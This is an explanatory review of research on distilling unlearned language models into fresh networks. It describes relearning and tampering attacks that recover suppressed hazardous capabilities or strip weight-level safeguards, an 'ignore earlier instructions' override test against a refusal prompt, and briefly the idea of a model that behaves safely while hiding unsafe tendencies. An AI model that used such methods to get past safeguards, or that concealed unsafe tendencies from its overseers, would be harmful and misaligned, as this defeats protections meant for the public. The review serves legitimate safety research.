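# Distillation into fresh networks: a way around weight-level safeguards and a way to make unlearning last

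## What are weight-level safeguards, unlearning and distillation?

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it mainly to turn large language models into smaller ones that cost less to run. It also matters for safety, because a student that starts from random weights (a fresh network) learns only from the teacher's outputs. Distillation may therefore fail to transfer a dangerous capability that remains in the teacher but no longer appears in its outputs. It may also fail to transfer a protection that resides in the teacher's weights.

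The weights, or parameters, of a language model are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Pretraining runs over trillions of tokens and lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Fine-tuning, which anyone who holds the weights can do, continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples.

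### Why protections for a public model must sit in its weights

A company that keeps its weights private can add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, account checks, and staff who look for misuse. Publishing the weights removes all of these safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable such tools. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filters too. The developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, the company returned to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

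A weight-level safeguard is a protection built into the model's parameters, so every copy of the model includes it. Its weakness is that an attacker with a copy can change those parameters. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) calls any attack that modifies the weights a tampering attack, and counts a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. The paper assumes an attacker with a limited budget, such as 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps (each step is one update of the weights). It also assumes the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost, because an attacker who could spend that much could train an unprotected model instead.

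Weight-level safeguards differ in what they target. Refusal training targets behaviour. The developer fine-tunes the model on example refusals or human ratings until it refuses dangerous requests, but the ability to answer them stays in the network. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes current safety fine-tuning as relying on small, localised structures in the model's internal representations, without deeply reorganising them.

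Unlearning aims to remove the capability itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that even if a prompt gets past an unlearned model's refusals, the model no longer has the hazardous knowledge the attacker wanted.

Other methods try to make the weights resist harmful fine-tuning, so that it makes slow progress or destroys the model's general ability before the harmful ability returns. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still holds after them. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, which raises the model's loss on harmful text and pushes its internal activations on that text towards random noise, while preserving its performance on harmless text. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*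 (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies sharpness-aware minimisation to unlearning. This technique looks for a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little to undo the forgetting. Such training usually reinforces one of the other safeguards (TAR starts from a model that already has one), and enough fine-tuning on enough data can still undo any of them.

### Three ways to unlearn

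Machine unlearning first drew interest as a response to privacy law, where the goal was a model equivalent to one trained without certain records. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025), the main study of distillation as an aid to unlearning, uses a definition better suited to dangerous capabilities. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of the capability to remove, and a retain set, with examples of the capabilities to keep. Neither set has to be part of the original training data. Further training then makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. Most methods add a forget loss to a retain loss, and they differ mainly in the forget loss.

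Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, turns ordinary training upside down for the forget set:

loss = −(cross-entropy on the forget set) + (cross-entropy on the retain set)

*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning made-up facts, traces this method to Liu and colleagues in 2022. Training lowers the total by raising the loss on forget examples, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 on that token. The loss is 6.9 at one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million. The forget term therefore keeps pushing the model to change long after it has stopped showing the capability, and the retain term has to preserve the model's other capabilities throughout.

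Unlearning does not always leave a model's other abilities intact. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used GradDiff to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the result on the biology part of Li and colleagues' WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, which consists of four-option questions about knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. Accuracy fell from 70% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that also reflects fluency, fell from 0.78 to 0.13, so the model had also lost much of its ability to hold a conversation.

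Maximising entropy, or MaxEnt, gives training a target that it can reach. On forget text it pushes the model's next-token probabilities towards the uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely:

loss = KL(model's distribution on forget text ‖ uniform distribution) + (cross-entropy on the retain set)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. With a vocabulary of K tokens, the divergence from uniform equals ln K minus the entropy of the model's distribution. Minimising it therefore makes the model as uncertain as possible, and the loss reaches zero when the model's predictions are uniform. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the intuition that an unlearned model should predict on forget text as a randomly initialised network would, because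 such a network has seen no data and has nothing to leak. However, the resemblance is only in the outputs, and weights that yield a uniform answer to a question about viruses can otherwise be very unlike random weights.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works inside the network. Its material is the activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. Li and colleagues, who devised it, draw a random vector u of length one before training and keep it fixed. Then, at one chosen layer, they compute two quantities:

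forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation of the model being trained at token t, h₀(t) is the activation of the original model at the same token, and c sets the size of the random target. The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α is a weight the developer chooses. Training moves all the activations on forget text towards the same random vector and keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

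*Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which still ranks RMU among the most widely used methods, explains the effect with an invented biography. The model should forget that someone's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If the activations for both parents end up at c·u, the later layers receive the same input for each, so the model has to give the same occupation for both or none at all.

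On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Overall accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but scores dropped heavily on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. Because RMU changes just three layers of the network, Li and colleagues acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

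### Telling suppression from removal

A model can get the same score on a test whether a capability has been suppressed or removed. A suppressed capability no longer appears in the model's outputs but comes back after a little training, whereas the model would have to learn a removed one again almost from nothing.

A relearning attack is the usual way to test whether unlearning removed a capability or only suppressed it. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on the kind of data it was meant to forget and records how fast the capability returns. In the notation of Fan and colleagues, the attacker starts from the unlearned weights θ and searches for a change δ such that θ + δ has a low loss on a small part of the forget set. The outcome depends a good deal on settings such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each update, so Lee and colleagues run the attack at several learning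 rates and count the run that recovers the most. By this test, most unlearning so far has only suppressed capabilities. Che and colleagues could undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 fine-tuning steps.

Even a network with no knowledge of a subject will learn it from enough examples, so an unlearned model's relearning speed is compared with that of an oracle model. The oracle is trained from the start on the same data, minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. If the unlearned model relearns no faster than its oracle, the attacker got no head start from its weights.

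Data filtering, in which the developer removes unwanted material from the pretraining data before training begins, is the practical way to approximate an oracle. A true oracle would require a perfect filter, but real filters miss some unwanted material and discard some harmless material. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering pipeline needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. According to their review, filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains, including knowledge related to biological weapons, and less well for tendencies such as toxicity. They also report that one implementation, applied to gpt-oss, was ineffective.

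A developer who has already trained a model would have to sort the entire pretraining set and pay for the training run again to filter its data. Unlearning is cheaper because it needs only a small set of labelled examples and some fine-tuning, but the cheap methods tend to suppress what the model learned rather than remove it.

### How distillation works

*KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the technique to 2006, when Bucilua and colleagues had a large model produce synthetic data and trained a small classifier on it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, introduced the version that language-model developers now use, in which the student model learns to match the teacher model's whole probability distribution.

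The procedure is simple to describe. The developer feeds the same text to both networks. At every position, each network produces a distribution over the next token. A loss measures how far the student's distribution p lies from the teacher's distribution q, and training adjusts the student's weights to shrink it. The teacher's weights stay as they are. The usual loss is the forward KL divergence:

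KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all tokens i of q(i) × ln( q(i) / p(i) )

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives the right answer the highest probability. The student is a fresh, untrained network, so it gives all three tokens equal probability.

| Next token | Teacher q | Student p | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
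| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.7 × ln(2.1) = 0.519 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.2 × ln(0.6) = −0.102 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.1 × ln(0.3) = −0.120 |

The contributions add up to 0.297. After some training, the student might give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which would reduce the divergence to 0.027. It reaches zero only when all three probabilities match the teacher's. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages this quantity over all positions in a text to get the loss for that text. The forward direction weights each term by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is largest when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. If the student gave Sydney only 0.01, that token alone would contribute about 0.6.

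Because the student in the example happens to be uniform, a model with the teacher's probabilities would also have a forget loss of 0.297 under MaxEnt. MaxEnt would flatten that model's probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a third each. Distillation does the reverse and trains the uniform student to match the teacher's probabilities.

Many distillation methods also soften both distributions by dividing the logits by a temperature above one before the softmax. At a temperature of two, the teacher's probabilities in the example become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. This gives the student a stronger signal about how the teacher ranks the less likely answers.

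All this requires the teacher's logits. When the developer has only text that the teacher wrote, the student is trained on the word "Canberra" without any of the three numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the target then collapses to a probability of one on the sampled token, the divergence becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and distillation becomes plain fine-tuning on the teacher's writing. Because a given context tends to occur only once, each token of sampled text carries far less information than the logits, and very little of it concerns answers to which the teacher assigns a low probability. If the teacher completed the same sentence thousands of times, the three cities would appear in a ratio of about 7 to 2 to 1, and the average push on the student's weights would equal the push from the logits.

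Access to logits depends on how the developer released the teacher. Many interfaces to closed models do not expose them, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. With an open-weight teacher, anyone can run the model and read the full distribution at every position in any text. Some recipes also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations, but Lee and colleagues match only outputs.

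### Why laboratories distil anyway

Developers use distillation mainly to reduce the cost of running a model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that Google's models of "Flash" size and below were trained this way. Storing the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take too much space, so Google approximated the distribution with a limited number of tokens, k. This still multiplied the storage for training data by k, but Google judged the increase worthwhile because it produced a good model that is cheaper to serve. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google also distilled smaller open-weight models. Their training loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

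Distillation can also reduce the amount of training a model needs. The French company Mistral derived the models in *Ministral 3* (2026), with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, from a parent with 24 billion. Training used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, while the comparable Qwen3 family used 36 trillion. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% on MMLU, and its parent scored 81.0%. Mistral made the first student by pruning the parent, which means cutting out its less important layers and dimensions, and made each smaller student by pruning the one before. A pruned student is not a fresh network, because it starts with a good part of its parent's weights and whatever is stored in them.

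A fresh network does not inherit the teacher's weights. It receives only the teacher's probability distributions on a chosen set of texts. If an open-weight teacher has unlearned virology and then gone through TAR, its outputs reflect both its lack of virology knowledge and its competence in everything else. Any remaining virology knowledge that a relearning attack could revive is a property of the weights, as is the resistance to fine-tuning. A developer distilling this model into a fresh network would want the student to lack that remaining knowledge, while someone seeking a copy that is easy to fine-tune would want it to lack the resistance. Both outcomes depend on what passes from teacher to student.

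## Does distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network make the forgetting last?

Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network makes the forgetting last longer, at least in small language models. In a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, Lee and colleagues found that a fresh network trained on an unlearned model's outputs relearns the unwanted capability much more slowly than the unlearned model does. In some tests, it relearned about as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Almost all the direct evidence comes from two experiments in that study. The first used an oracle as the teacher to test whether a model with ideal outputs would also resist relearning. The second used teachers unlearned with GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU.

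### Copying the outputs of an oracle

In the language version of the first experiment, the goal was to remove a model's Korean and keep its English. Lee and colleagues pretrained a scaled-down Gemma 2 with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean. The oracle model had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. They measured ability in each language by cross-entropy loss on 500,000 held-out tokens.

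The arithmetic version used 300-million-parameter models and synthetic problems, some written as equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and others as short stories about marbles or cookies. The goal was to remove multiplication and division, with numbers up to 20 and no remainders, while keeping addition and subtraction, with numbers up to 50. The original model trained on all four operations mixed with English text. Its oracle trained on the same mix, but with extra English replacing the multiplication and division problems. Models were scored on the share of problems they solved.

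Each oracle then served as the teacher for two students. The pretrained student started as the original model, which had already learned Korean or multiplication, and the fresh student started from random weights in the same architecture. Lee and colleagues trained both to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on the original model's training mixture, including the Korean or the multiplication. On Korean text, the students therefore learned to predict whatever a model trained only on English would predict. This was much more training than practical unlearning involves. The language students made a full pass through the mixture, about as much text as the original model saw in pretraining. By the end, both students' divergence from the oracle was close to zero.

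Lee and colleagues then ran the relearning attack, fine-tuning the pretrained student, the fresh student and the oracle for 500 steps on the forget data (about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic). They ran every attack at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and tested the model every five steps. At each test, they took the highest recovery across the learning rates as the worst case.

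The pretrained student regained Korean and multiplication quickly, while the fresh student and the oracle relearned them slowly, at nearly the same pace. The gap appeared at every learning rate and in the worst case.

Both students had the same architecture, trained on the same text towards the same targets, and ended with almost the same outputs. Only their starting weights differed, so the pretrained student's head start must have come from what it had learned before. Training had changed its behaviour but left much of the capability in place, which a test of outputs alone would have missed. The fresh student processed about a billion tokens of Korean during distillation but had no clear advantage over the oracle, which had processed none, so exposure to Korean text evidently does little for a network that never learns to predict it.

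Near-zero divergence on the training mixture doesn't guarantee identical behaviour on every prompt. An unusual prompt may have been able to elicit some of the pretrained student's Korean even before the attack. But a developer checking an unlearned model has the same problem, because they can test only a limited number of inputs.

### Other evidence that outputs can mislead

Later studies support the distinction between behaviour and capability with other methods and larger models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared fine-tuned models that had learned the same material in different orders. Two versions of Llama-3.2-1B gave nearly identical predictions on both the forget and the retain prompts but diverged once unlearning began, as did two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Models with 13 and 14 billion parameters also lost different amounts of mathematical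 ability depending on their training history, even at a very low learning rate. These models are up to 140 times the size of Lee and colleagues' language model, so models with matching outputs can have hidden differences at larger scales too. However, the study did not involve distillation into fresh networks.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the activations just before the final layer in unlearned networks with those in retrained networks, which had never seen the data. These activations could still differ even when the unlearned networks' outputs indicated successful forgetting. Such a difference does not prove that a capability will come back, so the relearning attack in Lee and colleagues' experiment is the stronger test.

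Closeness to an oracle can also be a misleading score. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) trained models on a stream of facts, some to forget and some to keep, and built a matched oracle by replaying the same stream without the facts to forget. Many researchers treat low divergence from such an oracle as the ground truth for successful unlearning, but the study found that this criterion can reward a model for knowledge it still has. Lee and colleagues' pretrained student also shows that a model can earn an almost perfect score and still relearn fast.

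*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal essay by the study's first author, calls oracle matching the study's core finding but draws a much broader conclusion. It argues that training produces weights that are useful for prediction in general, and that the same weights support many behaviours, rather than each capability having its own part of the network. Fine-tuning can suppress one behaviour without taking apart the structure beneath it, and a relearning attack only has to reconnect that structure. On this view, removing a capability for good means rebuilding much of the network, which always takes substantial compute, and the author suspects that no efficient method exists for a model that has finished training.

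The experiment shows only that a full pass of output matching leaves a capability easy to recover in two small models. It did not test methods that act directly on weights or activations, and the author admits having no formal argument for why fine-tuning must find the old structure first. For damaged or reset networks, the author says that enough damage to the weights appears necessary for lasting removal but isn't sufficient, so the developer still has to attack the network to find out whether the removal lasts.

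### Distilling real unlearned models

An oracle has little practical use as a teacher, because a developer who had one could release it directly. The second experiment therefore used teachers that a developer could make from an existing model. In this procedure, which Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then distils the result into a fresh network of the same architecture.

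They tried each unlearning method at eight learning rates and chose the rate that best balanced forgetting and retaining. GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for 100 steps on the language model and 10 on the arithmetic model, while RMU ran for 500 on each. In the table, a range covers all eight learning rates, and a single figure is for the chosen rate.

| Model | English loss (keep low) | Korean loss (make high) | Addition and subtraction (keep high) | Multiplication and division (make low) |
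|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| GradDiff | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.6 to 35.1 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.27 to 11.28 | 61.5% | 6.8% |

A Korean loss of 3.47 means that the original model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in 32. After MaxEnt, the probability was about one in 240,000. Gemma's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, so a perfectly uniform prediction would have a loss of about 12.45, and MaxEnt came within 0.1 of that. It raised the English loss by only 0.05. GradDiff pushed the Korean loss far beyond that of uniform guessing, as expected given that its forget term has no upper limit, but it also did little harm to English. In arithmetic, both methods removed nearly all ability to multiply and divide, and lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction by six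 to eight percentage points.

Lee and colleagues distilled on the same text they had used to pretrain the original model, without removing the Korean or the multiplication problems. With a MaxEnt teacher, the student learned to give nearly uniform predictions on the Korean half of the mixture. They trained the student for as many steps as the original model, so the method takes far more compute than unlearning alone.

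Lee and colleagues ran the same attack as before on every student, 500 steps at ten learning rates, and compared the students with their unlearned teachers and with the oracle. Every student was harder to retrain than its teacher, for all three unlearning methods and on both tasks. In some cases the student's relearning curve was close to the oracle's. The improvement held both at the attacker's best learning rate and on average across all ten. The students also kept the teachers' behaviour, so their slower relearning did not come from a failure to learn from the teachers.

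In the best cases, it made little difference to the fresh student whether its teacher was an oracle with no Korean in its weights or a MaxEnt model whose Korean was still there and came back quickly under attack. This makes the distillation result more useful than oracle matching alone.

### How much labelled data the method needs

In these experiments, the labelled examples used for unlearning made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Distillation needs no labels, because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on each text. Data filtering, by contrast, requires a decision about every document before training starts.

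Filters often make those decisions poorly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it discarded was harmless. The developer lost over 8% of the training data. Correcting a filter's mistakes requires another full training run, whereas with Unlearn-and-Distill a developer can check the teacher's outputs and adjust the unlearning before distilling.

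The figure of 0.01% exaggerates the difference in human effort, because nobody labels a whole pretraining set by hand. Filtering pipelines generally use a classifier, trained on a small labelled sample, to sort the rest. The unlearned model in Unlearn-and-Distill does a similar job, since it has learned from a small sample to respond differently to Korean and English. If unlearning generalises badly from that sample, the unlearned model will still show the capability on some of the distillation text, and the student will learn it there. Both methods therefore depend on how well a small labelled set represents the capability. Lee and colleagues' tasks made this simple, because Korean text looks nothing like English and multiplication problems are usually easy to recognise.

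### The weak case and the quality of the teacher

Distillation helped least with RMU on arithmetic, though the student still relearned more slowly than its teacher. Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the teacher. After RMU, the teacher solved 62% of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. After MaxEnt, it solved 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student therefore had a worse example of addition and subtraction, the skills it was supposed to keep, and some correct multiplication and division to copy.

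No other learning rate would have produced a clearly better RMU teacher. At the lowest rate, the model solved 76% of the addition and subtraction problems, which it was meant to keep solving, but also 23% of the multiplication and division problems, which it was meant to forget. A somewhat higher rate lowered these figures to 44% and 2.5%.

Teacher quality is a plausible explanation, which Lee and colleagues offer cautiously. The only evidence for it is one weak result out of six, and RMU also differs from MaxEnt in targeting activations rather than outputs. RMU was the worst teacher in the language experiments too, raising the English loss by at least 0.53 compared with 0.05 for MaxEnt, yet Lee and colleagues describe only the arithmetic student as disappointing. Perhaps a poor teacher does less harm when the retained and forgotten skills have little in common. A direct test would be to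 distil RMU models trained at several learning rates and see whether the students' resistance follows the teachers' scores.

The question matters more for larger models, where good teachers may be hard to make. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested existing unlearning methods on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method removed a skill, withstood attack and spared related skills all at once. One experiment used RMU to try to remove Qwen3-8B's skill in the programming language Perl while limiting the harm to its Python and Bash skills. Edits to a single layer met these conditions in all five runs. Edits to three or more layers met them in at most two of five, and often made the model give truncated or empty answers.

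All five clean single-layer models regained at least half of their lost Perl ability from eight training examples. Such a model would be nearly useless as a finished product, but it might still work as a teacher if its hidden Perl ability didn't pass to the student. Proud and Fram didn't test this, but they plan to try distilling from a filtered teacher in combination with deeper edits.

Proud and Fram also found that some models that had stopped giving an answer in one format still gave it in another, which is less encouraging for distillation. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test set. They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the refusing model whether each was correct. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the refusing model picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unmodified model. The deepest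 RMU edits weakened the model's ability to rank the correct completion of a sentence, but comparing its yes-or-no probabilities still identified every correct answer.

Those yes-or-no probabilities are outputs, so a student can learn from them if the distillation text contains similar questions. A developer would therefore have to test a teacher in many formats before concluding that it no longer shows the capability. Lee and colleagues scored their teachers by their loss on Korean text and by the problems they solved. These measures are reasonable for their tasks but would not reveal a capability that is missing in one format and present in another.

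### How demanding the oracle is as a standard

The protection a student gains by matching the oracle depends on how slowly the oracle learns the unwanted capability. A model trained only on English learns Korean fairly slowly because it has to acquire a new script, vocabulary and grammar. When the unwanted capability is close to wanted ones, even a model trained on filtered data may learn it almost at once.

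In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) studied such a case, with medicine as the capability to remove and biology as the closest one to keep. They trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters on web text after removing the most medical fifth. They then measured how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of biomedical writing, each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, about 0.0005% of the amount it had trained on. The smallest needed 0.13 million, so undoing the filter took no more tokens in the largest model, even though it had nine times as much pretraining.

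A student that matched this standard would have no hidden medical knowledge, but retraining it would still take very little compute. Glarou and Jaggi's filter was imperfect, so a true oracle would probably take longer to retrain. Part of the quick recovery may also come from learning the style of biomedical writing, which a model can pick up sooner than the medicine itself.

Their own method adds a step to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, it takes one step that raises the model's loss on some of the removed medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to make the model relearn the material, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. By this measure, a model can resist relearning better than one that never saw the data. They also tried a form of distillation in place of the loss-raising step, training the model to copy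 a small filtered model's predictions on medical text. In tests at 113 million parameters, raising the loss gave a better balance between resistance and general performance. They did not distil any of their finished models into a fresh network, so it's unknown whether the extra resistance would pass to a student.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a sense of how much a student could gain by becoming as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data. It reports attacks on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, some protected by RMU and others by various kinds of filter. At the largest size, retraining took 1.5 times as many tokens for a model trained without the filtered documents as for the RMU model, and 13 times as many when the filter had removed individual tokens instead. If Unlearn-and-Distill made a student only as resistant as document filtering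 did in this setting, an attacker would need just 50% more tokens than for the unlearned model. A student that matched token filtering would be far harder to retrain. The advantage of filtering over RMU also grew with model size, which is a reason to expect more from distillation in large models, provided that good enough teachers exist for them.

### What the experiments leave out

The models were tiny and barely trained by current standards. Even before unlearning, the language model had an English loss of 4.94, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of about one in 140. The arithmetic model was trained on about 100 million tokens, or one token for every three parameters. Larger networks may store a skill differently or connect it to more of their other abilities. Lee and colleagues also tested the unlearning of hazardous knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter model,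 but they used UNDO, in which the student is a damaged copy of its teacher and not a fresh network.

Teacher and student also had identical architectures, unlike in most commercial distillation, so neither experiment shows whether a difference in size would help or hurt. A smaller student may fail to copy some of the wanted behaviour. It might also relearn more slowly for reasons unrelated to forgetting, so a fair comparison would need an oracle of the student's size.

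Both experiments tested only one attack, relearning. This is a sensible choice because fine-tuning has repeatedly been among the most effective ways to recover suppressed capabilities, and 8 million tokens is a lot of data for attacking a model pretrained on 2 billion. But the attack ran for 500 steps, well below the 1,000 to 5,000 that Tamirisa and colleagues allow the attacker in their work on TAR. Lee and colleagues didn't try attacks that edit activations, remove a direction from the weights or search for unusual prompts. Those attacks should fail if the student truly lacks the capability, but testing relearning alone can't establish whether it does.

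### Attempts to extend the result

Nobody appears to have repeated Unlearn-and-Distill with a fresh language model at a larger scale. The closest studies use distillation for unlearning in other ways. *DUET* (2026), for example, trains a student to imitate a teacher that is an ordinary model with an added prompt telling it to refuse questions about a topic. The researchers told both models to ignore earlier instructions and asked them 500 questions about Harry Potter. The teacher's protection broke down, but the student still withheld the answers. This shows that distillation can turn a removable instruction into trained behaviour, but not that it removes the underlying knowledge, because the test involved no fine-tuning, which easily undoes behaviour such as refusal.

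*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a relearning attack on a model that takes both images and text. Its unlearning method includes distillation. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 20% of the visual data it was meant to forget, its accuracy on questions about that data rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Accuracy recovered more when they used more of the data. The small gain agrees with Lee and colleagues' general finding, but it does not isolate the effect of fresh weights, as the comparison between a pretrained student and a fresh one was meant to do.

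*Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) also combines forgetting with distillation, but in image generators. The teacher is trained on every class in a set of small images, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The student is a faster generator that learns to produce images in a single step and to leave out chosen classes. The researchers compared it with generators distilled from a teacher that had never seen those classes, and scored them by image quality and by performance on each forgotten class. They got similar scores by fine-tuning an ordinarily distilled generator to forget. Lee and colleagues' oracle experiment suggests caution about that similarity, because two networks can produce equally good outputs and still differ greatly in how fast they relearn.

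*UNO* (2025) runs the missing test on image generators, though without distillation. Its attack fine-tunes each unlearned generator for 50 steps on 20 examples of what it had forgotten, and does the same to a retrained oracle. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, every unlearned generator recovered more than the oracle, so the forgotten attribute had survived in the weights. On MNIST, every unlearned generator recovered less than the oracle, which is evidence against the suspicion in Lee's essay that no low-compute method can make forgetting last. However, the attack was short, the researchers ran it only once, and MNIST's handwritten digits are among the easiest images.

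## Why does a fresh network leave the hidden capability behind, and when does it leak through?

A fresh network leaves a hidden capability behind because training on the teacher's outputs doesn't teach it that capability. The capability leaks through when the teacher's probabilities still reflect it, which can happen even on harmless text. How much leaks depends on how thoroughly unlearning suppressed the capability in the teacher, how closely the harmless text resembles the unwanted kind and, in some experiments, whether the teacher and student started from the same weights.

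### Why training stops before the capability is gone

The distillation loss pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to q − p, where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. When the two match, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing, whatever else they contain. MaxEnt training on Korean text likewise stops changing the weights once the model's predictions on that text are uniform, so the weights that used to produce Korean may still be there.

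A fresh network starts with nearly uniform predictions on any text. A MaxEnt teacher's predictions on Korean text are also nearly uniform, so Korean text produces almost no gradient from the first step, while English text produces large gradients and the student develops the capabilities that English requires. A GradDiff teacher's predictions on Korean text are far from uniform, so the student does learn from them, but it learns wrong answers.

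A made-up network with two weights, a and b, shows the difference. Its output is a × b × the input, and it has learned to triple numbers with a = 1 and b = 3. Unlearning trains it to output zero for every input. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the smaller one, a, changes faster. If the steps are small, b² − a² stays at 8, and training ends with a = 0 and b = √8, or about 2.83. The output is now zero for every input, but b has kept 94% of its original value.

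Suppose an attacker retrains this network to triple the number one. The first push on a is about 8.5 in size. In a fresh network with both weights at 0.01, which distillation towards zero would barely move, the first push is 0.03, nearly 300 times smaller, even though both networks gave almost the same outputs before the attack. Real networks have billions of weights, and researchers don't know how often a skill divides this neatly into a switch and a store. The example shows only that training can produce the right outputs through a small change to the weights that leaves most of a skill in place.

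### Lee's account, and what in it is conjecture

Bruce Lee, the study's first author, explains the same difference in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* through a loose comparison with sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. For example, the number of heads in 1,000 tosses is enough to estimate a coin's bias. But a total of 520 heads doesn't show which tosses came from which day, so nobody could use it to remove Tuesday's tosses.

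In Lee's view, a pretrained network's weights are a summary of this kind. Fine-tuning changes how the network uses that summary but doesn't replace it. A fresh student network builds its own summary from the teacher's outputs alone.

The oracle-matching experiment supports part of this, because the students' starting weights determined how fast they relearned. The rest is conjecture. Lee suggests, in an explanation labeled speculative, that a fresh student should lack the capability because networks interpolate within the range of their training data. A student trained on acceptable outputs would learn to cover that range, and a hidden capability might lie outside it, where the student would have to extrapolate.

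That last step is plausible for Korean, which an English-only model can hardly reach by interpolation, but less plausible for multiplication, which is repeated addition. Under the study's relearning attack, even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% accuracy on the forgotten operations.

Lee also extends the argument to deception, suggesting that if a model behaves safely while keeping unsafe tendencies in its weights, a fresh student might learn only the safe behaviour. The experiments on Korean and arithmetic do not test this. Lee bases the hope on research into subliminal learning, which at the time seemed to show that hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting weights.

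### What subliminal learning is

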